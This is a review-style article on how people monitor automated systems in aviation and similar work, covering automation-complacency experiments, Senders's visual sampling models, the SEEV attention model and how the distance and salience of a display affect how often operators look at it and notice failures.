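# Display placement and salience in the monitoring of automated systems

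## Why people stop looking at automated systems

Most people who monitor automated systems have other work to do at the same time. A pilot may fly an approach by hand while a computer controls the engines. A driver steers while cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead, and a plant operator adjusts one process while a controller holds the temperature of another. Somebody still has to check the automated part, because it can fail when sensors develop faults, people configure the system wrongly, or conditions outside it change, as Stasch and Mack note in *When automation fails*. People usually do this by eye, when their other work allows. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that people in this position often check too seldom and miss failures that were visible on the panel the whole time. Designers can change where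 a display sits and how strongly it stands out from its surroundings, and both affect how often people look and what they notice.

An *automated indicator* is a gauge, light or label that shows what an automated system is doing, or the state of the thing it controls. *Sampling* means looking at an information source periodically to check its state. Researchers usually measure sampling with a camera that tracks the eyes. They divide the display or scene into regions called *areas of interest*, then count the glances at each one per unit of time or calculate its *dwell share*, the percentage of viewing time a person spends on it. A driver who looks at the dashboard for three seconds in every minute gives it a dwell share of 5%. These measures record where the eyes point, which is a fairly good but imperfect guide to what a person takes in.

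*Complacency* here means checking an automated system less often than some standard of good monitoring requires, and so missing its failures or catching them late. The term doesn't imply smugness, as it does in ordinary speech. Researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about which standard to use.

### Four gauges and two other jobs

Much of the evidence comes from one computer task, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which Comstock and Arnegard described in a 1990 NASA report. It is a crude flight simulation with three jobs in separate windows of one screen. The first job is to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick. The second is to manage fuel by switching pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops working for a minute. The third is to watch four gauges showing temperatures and pressures.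 In the complacency experiments, people do the first two jobs by hand and the computer does the third.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) defines an automation failure as an engine malfunction that the computer does not detect. Normally each gauge's pointer wobbles around the middle of its scale, and a green "OK" light stays on above the gauges. Occasionally a pointer shifts and wobbles around another point, which indicates a malfunction. If the automation is working, a red warning light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. If the automation fails, the red light stays off and the green light stays on, so the displaced pointer is the only sign of trouble. The person has to notice it and press the key for that gauge within ten seconds of the start of the malfunction, when the software resets the pointer anyway.

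So the most conspicuous automated indicator on the panel shows "OK" throughout the event that the person is supposed to catch. Because of the ten-second limit, a person must also look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or sixty times in ten minutes, to be sure of catching every failure. In the 1992 experiment, each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the computer detected 14 or 9 of them, depending on the group. A person who looked sixty times would therefore find two failures that the computer missed in the first case and seven in the second.

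### What people miss

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on this simulation in 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed at a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Participants detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes with the automation.

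People detected nearly every failure when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is probably the most useful of the results, because it rules out the simplest explanations for missed failures, that the gauges were too hard to read or that half an hour was too long to stay alert. People missed failures when other tasks also needed their visual attention.

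The researchers had predicted that variable automation would keep people looking. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form an early view of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. If the automation keeps changing, that view never settles. A result in the 1992 report, which covers a 24-person experiment of the same design, fits this explanation. Within the constant groups, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 malfunctions in 16 or only 9. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes had plenty of reason to watch it, and still did badly. At a detection rate of one third, between four and five of those seven faults would have run their full ten seconds without a response.

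For the last 20 minutes of that experiment, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. Detection in the constant group improved but never reached the level of the variable group. The instructions probably lowered detection in both groups. The researchers told people to focus on tracking and fuel, though they also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to supervise it. People who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them.

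Another experiment in the same report supports a similar conclusion, though with a rougher measure. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time, planted small irregularities in it, and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People reported 50% of the irregularities when tracking was automated, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel management. These figures depend on memory as well as on looking. The researchers avoided asking after every block so that people would not start hunting for irregularities.

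Even two failures in ten minutes is far more than anyone would accept from a real aircraft system. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Most of the people who only had to watch the gauges caught the failure, but only about half of those who also had to manage tracking and fuel did. Fewer people noticed a failure in the last ten minutes of the session than in the first ten. The data are coarse because each person contributes only one hit or miss, but a fault after a long stretch of faultless service is the situation that worries safety engineers.

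### Where the attention goes

The most widely used explanation is about attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from a review of the research that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. If a person neglects a manual tracking task, the target drifts off within seconds, whereas neglecting the automated gauges almost never has bad consequences. The person therefore looks at the gauges less and the tracking task more, and when nothing bad happens, shifts a little further. On this account, complacency is a way of dividing limited attention, and it can be sensible until the automation fails.

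In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not remove the complacency, so training may not be enough to fix the problem. They also linked complacency to automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. They treated the two as overlapping products of the same attentional processes.

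The behaviour may also come from learned habit. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. The network reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of occasionally returning control to the person. If a general learning mechanism can produce this whole pattern, then detection rates alone cannot show that people missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. They might have looked and, out of habit, done nothing. This matters in practice because moving a gauge helps people who aren't looking at it but may do little for those who already are. Telling the two apart requires eye-movement data, which the early experiments did not collect.

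### When is a miss complacency?

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000, that a missed fault does not by itself show complacency. A person with several things to watch must spend most of the time not looking at any given one of them. Even an ideal observer, who divided looks among the tasks in the best possible way, would sometimes miss a brief fault. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person sampled the source less often than the ideal observer would have. Moray called someone who samples too often "sceptical", which is also an error because the extra looks are taken from other tasks.

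The detection rates in the gauge task can be used to estimate how often people looked at the gauges. Suppose a person checks all four gauges every *T* seconds and always recognises a displaced pointer. A failure lasts ten seconds, so if *T* is longer than ten, the chance that a look falls within the failure is 10/*T*. Detecting 82% of failures then requires a look about every 12 seconds, and detecting 33% requires one about every 30. Whether a look every 30 seconds is too few depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how far the target drifts during each look away from it. The experiments did not specify how serious either one is.

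Moray and Inagaki also warned that the label of complacency blames the operator, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

The ideal observer has proved hard to define. One standard comes from signal theory, which shows that a reading that fluctuates no faster than *W* cycles per second can be fully reconstructed from 2*W* samples per second. But a person supervising automation doesn't need to reconstruct every fluctuation, and the formula ignores the person's other tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a standard for this simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In their model, the best sampling strategy doesn't depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model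 to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse as trust builds.

That result weakens the simple story but doesn't refute all of it. People with constant automation were still further from the optimum than people with variable automation, so something about constancy made their monitoring worse, even if "complacency" is the wrong name for it. The 1992 experiment also provides evidence against Moray and Inagaki's argument. The variable group caught many more failures, yet its tracking and fuel management were no worse. If closer monitoring didn't harm the other tasks, the constant group could have done it too, so its own level of monitoring is unlikely to have been optimal.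 But the experiment had only 24 people, so a small loss in tracking could easily have gone undetected.

Later researchers mostly kept the concept but asked for stricter evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency involves monitoring below some standard, and added that the shortfall must visibly affect performance. Merritt and colleagues (2019) likewise define it as sub-optimal monitoring. When the optimal rate of monitoring is unknown, researchers can instead compare how often the same people look at a source with and without automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) did this with air traffic controllers. The controllers who missed a conflict that the automation had failed to flag had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

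SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article in an aviation safety reference, describes two objections from critics. The first is that nobody can show that people check a display too rarely without rigorously establishing the optimal rate. The second is that detection also depends on how clearly the signal stands out from the noise and how much evidence a person wants before acting. The second objection applies to a pointer that wobbles constantly, because one quick look may catch it near the middle of its scale even after it has shifted.

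Both sides of the dispute over the word accept that operators can look only so often, that other tasks compete for those looks, and that a panel can waste the few it gets. For a designer, these points matter more than the word. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of the use and misuse of automation listed the salience of automation state indicators among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload and the reliability and consistency of the automation. The indicators are easier to change than the other factors, because workload often comes with the job and no one would make a good system less consistent just to keep its operator alert. In an early attempt, researchers moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. The SEEV model, which predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value, gives reasons why such a move might or might not work. The design question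 is whether a display can reduce the effort of each look or prompt a look when one is needed.

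## The SEEV model: what draws the eyes to a display

The SEEV model's idea of expectancy comes from experiments that the human factors researcher John Senders ran in the 1950s and 1960s. Senders asked people to watch four or six dials and press a switch whenever a pointer passed a limit. Each pointer followed a sum of at least 40 sine waves with random starting points, so nobody could predict its path, but Senders knew how fast it could change. He described this speed by the signal's *bandwidth*, its highest frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz drifts slowly, while one with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz can swing across the dial and back in about two seconds and passes the limit far more often.

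### How often to look at a dial

Senders wanted to predict how often people would look at each dial. He started from the sampling theorem and its standard of 2*W* readings per second for a signal of bandwidth *W*. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, explain the models he built on it. In the simplest, a person looks at a dial 2*W* times per second at regular intervals, and each look lasts *D* seconds. The dial then takes up a fraction *T* of the person's time:

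*T* = 2*W* × *D*

For a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz and looks of 0.3 seconds, *T* is 0.288, or about 29 seconds of looking in every 100. If the fractions for all the dials add up to more than 1, a person cannot keep up. Before building a panel, a designer can therefore check whether a person could also monitor another gauge.

Senders never believed that people look at dials at regular intervals, and with several dials the schedules would collide. In his next model, the person chooses each dial at random, with a probability equal to that dial's share of the total bandwidth. If four dials have bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, they get 7%, 13%, 27% and 53% of the looks. The average interval between looks at a dial is *D* divided by the dial's probability, or 4.5 seconds for the slowest dial if each look lasts 0.3 seconds. But because the choice is random, about one interval in ten at the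 slowest dial would last ten seconds or more, which is as long as a failure stayed visible in the gauge experiments on complacency.

People can do better than this if they use what they saw last time. Senders's illustration was someone reading near a swimming pool while a baby crawls about on the grass. The closer the baby was to the water at the last look, the sooner the reader should look up again. For a dial, the calculation depends on the autocorrelation ρ, which measures how well the reading now predicts the reading τ seconds later. For a signal that contains all frequencies up to *W* equally,

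ρ(τ) = sin(2π*W*τ) / (2π*W*τ)

If the last reading was *Y* and the pointer's overall standard deviation is σ, the best guess after τ seconds is ρ*Y*, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²). For example, suppose a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, a standard deviation of 100° and a limit at 100° was last seen at 70°. After 0.1 seconds it is probably still near 69°, and the chance that it is past the limit is 3.6%. That chance peaks at about 24% after 0.47 seconds, then settles near 16% as the old reading stops being informative. In one version of the model the person looks again when the chance peaks, and in another as soon as it exceeds a fixed level.

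This model offers a fairly natural explanation of why people neglect automated gauges. A controller that works well keeps the gauge's pointer near the middle of the scale, so people see a reading far from the limit each time they look, which justifies a long wait before the next look. The calculation of that wait leaves out failed sensors and wrong settings because the pointer's past movements don't predict them.

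Senders's results matched the basic idea well. Five people watching four dials looked at each one about 2.44*W* times per second, slightly more than the theorem requires, and the correlation between bandwidth and looking rate was 0.98. With six dials, the rate still rose almost linearly with bandwidth, but the slope was only about 0.6. A later replication with 86 people and a modern eye tracker also found a slope of about 0.6.

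Six dials were probably too many for people to look at each one as often as the theorem requires. In the replication, looks lasted from roughly 0.4 seconds on the slowest dial to 0.6 seconds on the fastest, so meeting the requirement would take about 1.25 seconds of looking every second. People spread their looks more evenly instead, looking at the slowest dial more than three times as often as required and at the fastest about half as often.

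Eisma and colleagues also report results that a model based on bandwidth alone can't explain. People tended to look at a dial when its pointer was close to the limit or moving fast. Senders had trained his participants for more than 30 hours and thought their scanning took about ten hours to settle, but people in the replication were already looking more at the fast dials after 20 seconds, when they could hardly have learned the statistics of six signals. People who sampled the dials better also caught more of the crossings, with a correlation of 0.78.

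Researchers disagree about the factor of two as well. Neville Moray argued that one look per event is enough. Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues (2021), in *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, used both standards in a task with four moving pointers, each of which the participant had to reset as it reached a target. Pointers with targets near the start of the scale needed more resets and so earned more points. People looked most at the busiest pointers, and when the busy ones changed from trial to trial, they adapted almost at once. The positions of the targets made this easier because people could see which pointer would need attention soonest. More importantly, the busiest pointer was also the most valuable. An automated indicator is harder to monitor because it rarely changes but matters a great deal when it does.

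### The formula

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues have been developing the SEEV model since 2001. It keeps Senders's bandwidth as the measure of expectancy and adds salience, effort and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person at work in a cockpit or similar setting. Their formula for each area of interest is

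attractiveness = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

The capital letters stand for the salience, effort, expectancy and value of the area, and the small letters for the weight of each in guiding the eyes. Effort is the only term with a minus sign. Gore and colleagues call the result a probability, but the results for different areas need not add up to 1. In *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015), the simulation calculates the attractiveness of every area about three times a second, and the eye then moves or stays put with probabilities proportional to those figures.

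In MIDAS, effort is the visual angle between the area and the current point of gaze, divided by 90°, up to a maximum of 1. A display 36° away therefore has an effort of 0.4. The analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, which the software converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. Only unpredictable change counts towards expectancy. An altimeter needle that falls at a steady rate during a controlled descent has a bandwidth of zero, because the pilot learns nothing new from it. Good automation makes many instruments behave this way, which lowers their expectancy.

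In MIDAS, salience is a property of an event, such as an alert. A change scores 1 if it does not increase brightness, 2 if it does, 3 if it increases brightness and also moves, and 4 if it flashes. With equal weights, a flashing alert's salience would count for more than expectancy and value combined, which can total at most 2.

The value of an area is its relevance to a task multiplied by the priority of that task, summed over all the tasks the person is doing. Gore and colleagues give the example of a pilot for whom avoiding a collision has a priority of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has relevances of 0 and 0.4, so its value is 0.08. An instrument that is essential to a task can still have a low value if the person gives that task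 a low priority. The researchers in the complacency experiments lowered the value of the gauges by telling people to concentrate on tracking and fuel.

### A worked example

Suppose a person flies an aircraft by hand, manages its fuel and supervises an automatic controller whose status appears on a separate display. The scores below are illustrative, and every weight is 1. Effort is the distance from the flying display, where the eyes spend most of their time. The full model would recalculate effort after each eye movement.

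| Source | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying task | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Fuel task | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Automation status | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The three attractiveness scores add up to 3.8, so the status display gets 0.6/3.8, or 16% of the looks. If the designer moves it from 36° to 9° away, which cuts its effort to 0.1 on the MIDAS scale, its share rises to 22%. If the designer also raises its salience to 0.4, the share becomes 27%. Since the shares add up to 100%, the other tasks lose what the status display gains. The flying task's share falls from 53% to 45%, which is nearly two thirds of the total loss. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many looks the flying task can lose without harm, which the formula doesn't show.

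There is something odd about adding expectancy to value. Even if the status display had an expectancy of zero, it would still score 0.8 for value, and the simulated eye would keep returning to a display that never changes. A person who weighed up the benefit of each look would multiply the chance of seeing something new by its importance. *Integrating the HFACS Framework and Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* describes a version of this kind for expert pilots, which multiplies expectancy by value and drops salience and effort altogether. A hybrid that multiplies expectancy by value but keeps the other two terms shows how much depends on this choice:

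attractiveness = S − EF + (EX × V)

The status display now starts at 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.08, which is below zero, so it gets no looks. The next table compares the two formulas.

| Formula | Status display | Flying | Fuel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Original | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| Adding | Closer | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Adding | Closer and more salient | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Multiplying | Original | 74% | 26% | 0% |
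| Multiplying | Closer | 70% | 25% | 6% |
| Multiplying | Closer and more salient | 58% | 21% | 22% |

When the terms are added, moving the display and making it more salient contribute about equally. In the hybrid, moving it achieves little by itself, and most of the gain comes from salience. In the version for experts, which omits salience and effort, the status display gets 6% of the looks in all three designs, so the redesign has no effect. *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* notes a similar problem with SEEV and related models, whose results vary considerably with the factors and calculation method that researchers choose. People look at a quiet automated indicator less often than the sum implies, judging by how few failures they catch, but they don't ignore it completely.

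### From looking to noticing

Dwell share matters to safety because it affects whether a person notices a failure in time. The N-SEEV model, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested on pilots in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, extends SEEV to predict noticing. The SEEV formula first moves a simulated eye around the displays at two fixations, or pauses, per second. An event with its own salience, expectancy and value then appears, and the simulation records how long the eye takes to reach it. This time depends partly on where the eye is when the event appears, so the researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each condition. The event counts as missed if the eye hasn't reached it within 7.5 seconds.

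A simplified calculation shows how dwell share relates to misses. In 7.5 seconds there are 15 fixations. If each has the same independent chance *p* of landing on the indicator, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^15. The miss rate is then 74% for an indicator that gets 2% of fixations, 46% for one that gets 5%, and 21% for one that gets 10%. Doubling the share again to 20% would only reduce the miss rate to about 4%. So redesign should help most with indicators that people hardly look at.

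Automated gauges seem to belong to that group. The poorer results in the complacency experiments fit a rate of about one look every 30 seconds, which is one fixation in 60, or slightly under 2%.

The calculation ignores the tendency of a salient event to attract the eye, which makes misses less likely. But it also treats every look as a detection and ignores that people often stay on one display for several fixations in a row, so 15 fixations give fewer than 15 separate chances to catch the event.

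The miss rate depends heavily on the 7.5-second limit. With 5% of fixations, the simplified rate is 60% for a 5-second limit and 36% for a 10-second limit. Wickens and colleagues admit they had "no firm basis" for their figure beyond the fit to data. It gave the best match to an earlier experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter on simulated changes in a flight mode annunciator (FMA), the text field that names the autopilot's modes. It also gave the best correlation with the pilot data that Wickens and colleagues then used to test the model.

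### How well the model fits

SEEV predicts ordinary scanning well. In three studies of light-aircraft pilots, it explained more than 90% of the variation in dwell share between areas of interest. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed attention for pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. It also reports correlations above 0.95 for how quickly and how often people noticed the simulated mode changes, but the researchers had adjusted the model to fit that experiment. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) extended the approach to predict how misses and response times would depend on an alert's distance from the point of gaze, its colour similarity to other items, and moving clutter. The researchers used parameter values chosen by a modeller or subject expert, as a designer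 would have to for a display that doesn't exist yet.

Predicting whether pilots will notice unexpected events is a harder test of the model, and the one that matters most for automation failures. Wickens and colleagues pooled results from 25 simulator studies in which pilots met unusual events. They compared the model's predictions with miss rates in six conditions, which differed in where the event appeared, how surprising it was, and whether the pilot was following a display that draws the planned flight path as a tunnel. Predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7.

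This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. With only six points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The modellers also had a lot of freedom in choosing the settings. To represent the tunnel display, they raised the value and expectancy of the pilot's main instrument to 1.0, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 without the tunnel. They had earlier work on pilots' scanning to guide them, but settings like these produce much of the effect that they were testing for. A conference version of the work, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), called the method "postdictive" and acknowledged that critics could object to the choice of conditions, because the modellers had picked ones with plenty of data and strong effects.

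The model also underestimated the effect of surprise. The observed difference between the first event of its kind in a study and later ones was about 2.7 times the predicted difference. Part of this gap may exist because more of the studies with truly surprising events used the tunnel display. But Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. In the model, a total surprise only lowers the event's expectancy from 0.2 to 0, whereas a pilot who has never seen a failure may not be considering the possibility at all. If so, the model will overestimate how well pilots detect first failures.

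Wickens and colleagues recommend using such models to find poor designs and narrow down what to test with real pilots, rather than to work out the best layout. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) likewise presents its model as an aid for choosing among possible layouts. The evidence supports that use, but it doesn't support relying on a predicted miss rate to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

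SEEV's four terms don't explain everything people do with their eyes. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human-Machine Interaction*, found SEEV an excellent tool for interpreting eye-tracking results but argued that it should include perceptual rules of thumb. For example, when people judged whether two moving objects would collide, they followed the objects smoothly if the paths met at a shallow angle, but looked back and forth between an object and the crossing point if the angle was larger.

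### Blocking peripheral vision

If people were already looking at the right dials after 20 seconds, something on the panel must have been guiding them. The obvious candidate is movement, which people can see fairly well in their peripheral vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this at Delft University of Technology in *Expectancy or Salience?* by blocking peripheral vision. Thirty-three students watched one-minute videos of Senders's six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. Each student saw seven videos twice, once with the whole panel visible and once through a circular window that followed their gaze, with everything outside it grey. The window was 8.3° across and each dial 5.3°, so students could see only one whole dial at a time.

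The slope of glance rate on bandwidth averaged 0.47 in full view but 0.095 through the window, where people looked at slow and fast dials almost equally often. Even the best participant reached only 0.34 with the window. People also tended to look at a dial while its pointer was moving fast, but only in full view.

Detection of crossings fell from 47% to 31%, but this result is less reliable than the gaze results because it depends on how often people pressed the bar. Crossings came about once a second, and a press counted as correct if it fell within half a second of one, no matter which dial the person was watching. More than half of random presses would have counted as correct. People pressed 0.59 times per second in full view and 0.37 times through the window, so part of the difference in detection may come from a greater readiness to press in full view.

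Expectancy did play some part. Over a minute, people gradually spent more of their time looking at the faster dials, even with the window. But with the dials in full view, they strongly favoured the fast ones from the first 15 seconds. Much of what Senders attributed to learned expectations was therefore probably a response to visible movement, at least in people with little practice. Eisma and colleagues point out that people might rely more on what they had learned after hours of practice with a fixed layout. Their participants had no fixed layout to learn, because each video arranged the dials differently.

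These findings suggest a problem for automated indicators. A moving pointer attracts the eye without any effort by the designer, but good automation keeps the pointer steady. The wobbling pointers in the complacency experiments were worse, because people could not tell from movement in the corner of the eye whether the system had failed.

The seven layouts also tested effort. In the easiest, the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel and the slowest were at the edges. The hardest reversed this arrangement. People matched their looks to bandwidth better when the fast dials were central, both in full view and through the window. Peripheral vision can't be the whole reason, since the window blocked it. One explanation is shorter eye movements. Another is that people often look at the middle of a panel whatever is there, so a slow dial in the middle draws looks away from the fast ones.

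Eisma and colleagues take these results as support for two design rules that Wickens had proposed. Designers should match salience to value, so that important events capture attention, and should place sources that people expect to check often close together, so that the eyes travel less. The rules are slightly awkward to combine for an automated indicator, because it has high value but rarely changes. An important change in it should stand out, yet under the second rule it can sit further away and leave the central space to busier displays.

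That is sensible for routine scanning, where the aim is to save eye movements, but less obviously right for a rare and dangerous failure. In *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, Steelman-Allen (2011) had people steer along a tunnel display while watching for alerts at the side. The thesis recommends placing critical alerts that people don't expect close to the central display but away from other moving items. Because space near the centre is limited, designers may have to choose between efficient scanning and early notice of the rare event.

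### Predicting experts from expectancy and value alone

Research on anaesthetists appears to contradict the Delft results. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, asked 61 doctors, 30 junior and 31 senior, to anaesthetise a simulated patient while wearing eye trackers. Experts in the field estimated the expectancy and value of four groups of areas: the patient, the monitoring equipment, the paperwork, and the drugs and other equipment. The researchers left out salience and effort. Across the four groups and five phases of the procedure, predicted and observed dwell shares correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.845 in an earlier study of the same procedure. Grundgeiger and colleagues also cite studies in which adding effort, or both salience and effort, did not improve the predictions for experts.

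The anaesthetists' results may not mean that salience and effort have no effect on where experts look, or that moving or highlighting an indicator would leave their dwell shares unchanged. Unlike the students in Delft, the anaesthetists were doing a familiar job with familiar equipment, so they knew where to find things and when they would need them. The areas of interest were also large and very different from one another, so a model could get a high correlation by predicting that doctors read the paperwork before the procedure and watch the patient during it. That leaves little for salience or effort to explain.

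The doctors could also look in the right places and still miss an important change. While they were inserting the breathing tube, the simulated patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats per minute, and only 13 of the 61 noticed. During this time they spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the patient and about 0.6% on the monitoring equipment. In the simplified N-SEEV calculation, that 0.6% share gives a miss rate of 91%. The observed rate was 79%, and some of the doctors who noticed may have heard the change in the pulse tone. The agreement is rough, as the study wasn't designed to test that calculation. But it suggests that people can look where their task requires and still be unlikely to see a rare change elsewhere.

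Grundgeiger and colleagues treat the version with only expectancy and value as a standard for good scanning, because those two factors ought to guide an expert. Doctors whose gaze matched it more closely during the tube insertion knew slightly more about the patient's condition, but the correlation was only 0.26. The researchers suggest more salient displays as one way to help, although their model leaves salience out. The suggestion is consistent with the model, because salience may add little to a prediction of where experts look from minute to minute and still determine whether they notice a sudden change.

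Effort may also have failed to improve the predictions because designers of cockpits and operating rooms usually put the most important and busiest displays within easy view. Effort is then low wherever expectancy and value are high, so adding it to the model provides almost no new information, even if distance strongly influences where people look. Researchers can't separate these influences by observing people in a well-arranged workplace. They have to move a display while keeping its content and importance the same.

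## Moving an automated indicator closer

People may read a distant display more slowly or less accurately, and they may also look at it less often. Most experiments have measured speed and accuracy, because a researcher can put a number at a known angle, ask people to read it and time the answer. But operators have to decide for themselves when to look at an automated indicator, so how often they look matters more than how quickly or accurately they read it.

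### Eye movements and head movements

The idea that distance hurts performance more once people have to turn their heads is old. In *Some Aspects of the Selective Process in the Functional Visual Field*, Sanders (1970) reviewed experiments in which people responded to signals at various angles from each other. Performance fell non-linearly as the angle grew, and Sanders connected this with the eye and head movements needed to get from one signal to the other.

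*Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule of thumb that came from such work. People can take in a display within about 3° of the point of gaze without moving their eyes. From there to about 20–25°, in the *eye field*, they only have to move their eyes. Further out, in the *head field*, they have to turn their head and eventually their body. On a screen 60 cm away, 3° covers about 3 cm and 25° about 28 cm.

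In *Auditory Preemption versus Multiple Resources*, Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt (2005) had 36 students use a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on target while reading out phone numbers that appeared about every ten seconds. The numbers appeared on top of the tracking display or 7.5°, 15°, 32° or 45° away from it. Between 15° and 32°, each extra degree added 2.5 units to the tracking error. Beyond 32°, each degree added 5. On these figures, moving a display from 45° to 32° would reduce the error by about 65 units, while moving it from 32° to 15° would reduce it by only about 43, even though the second move is longer. Wickens and colleagues advise designers to keep displays within 25° to 30° of each other so that people don't have to turn their heads.

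MIDAS, the NASA simulation that contains a version of SEEV, ranks these two moves in the opposite order. Its effort score rises linearly with the angle up to 90°, so moving an indicator from 45° to 32° reduces the score by 0.14, and moving it from 32° to 15° reduces it by 0.19. A designer who relied on MIDAS would probably underestimate the benefit of eliminating a head movement and overestimate the benefit of small rearrangements near the centre.

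Moving the numbers outwards also harmed tracking more than reading. Tracking error rose by 70% and performance on the phone numbers worsened by 30%, although the students were told to treat both tasks as equally important. Someone flying by hand while supervising a distant gauge would likewise make an immediate flying error with each look, which gives them a reason to look less. Students also tracked worse when the numbers were below the tracking display than when they were to its right.

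Warden and colleagues got a different result with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view. Twenty-six students judged whether a number was above or below 45, or whether the difference between two numbers was above or below 37. The number they had to find appeared 2°, 16°, 32° or 50° to the right of their starting point. Neither response time nor errors changed significantly over the whole range. Errors did rise between 2° and 16°, though only just significantly (*p* = 0.048). The students seldom turned their heads at 16° but did so more at 32°, where their accuracy recovered. Warden and colleagues suggest that people may avoid head movements because of the physical effort rather than the time they take.

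Two features of the headset experiment help reconcile the two sets of results. The students had no vehicle or cursor to control, so looking away didn't hurt their performance on another task. The distance also stayed the same throughout each block of trials, so they knew where the next number would appear and could get ready to turn.

The kind of judgement also matters. In *Information Access Costs with a Wide-Angle Desktop Display*, Poole, Warden and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a pair of grid coordinates fell inside a marked zone on a map, with the coordinates and the map 16° to 128° apart. Response time rose linearly with distance, and errors did not change. *Information Access Costs With an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display* (Poole, Warden and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task on a headset. Distance slowed people considerably more than on the monitor, and head movements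 added more delay from about 32°, but accuracy again did not fall. The effect of a given angle therefore depends on the device, the direction, what people have to do with the information and what else they are doing, so no single curve can describe it.

All of these experiments required people to look at the distant display. Luo and Franchak (2025) came closer to the operator's situation by letting people decide how often to look. They recorded eye, head and body movements while people gathered information from models at different angles. People looked less often at models at larger angles, where looking took more head and body movement. Warden and colleagues cite a similar finding from an experiment with objects 45° to 135° apart, in which people relied more on memory when the angle was large. These findings support the effort term in SEEV fairly directly. But people in both experiments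 needed the information to continue their task, whereas a person flying by hand can continue for a long time without reading an automated gauge.

Cockpit guidance already uses angles of this size. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) lists a rule that accepts some annunciations (status and warning labels) within 35° if they come with a distinctive tone or with a master warning or caution light within 15°, and if a pilot has evaluated the arrangement. The rule doesn't rely on pilots finding a distant label by routine scanning, because the tone or light alerts them to it.

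### The gauges at the centre of the screen

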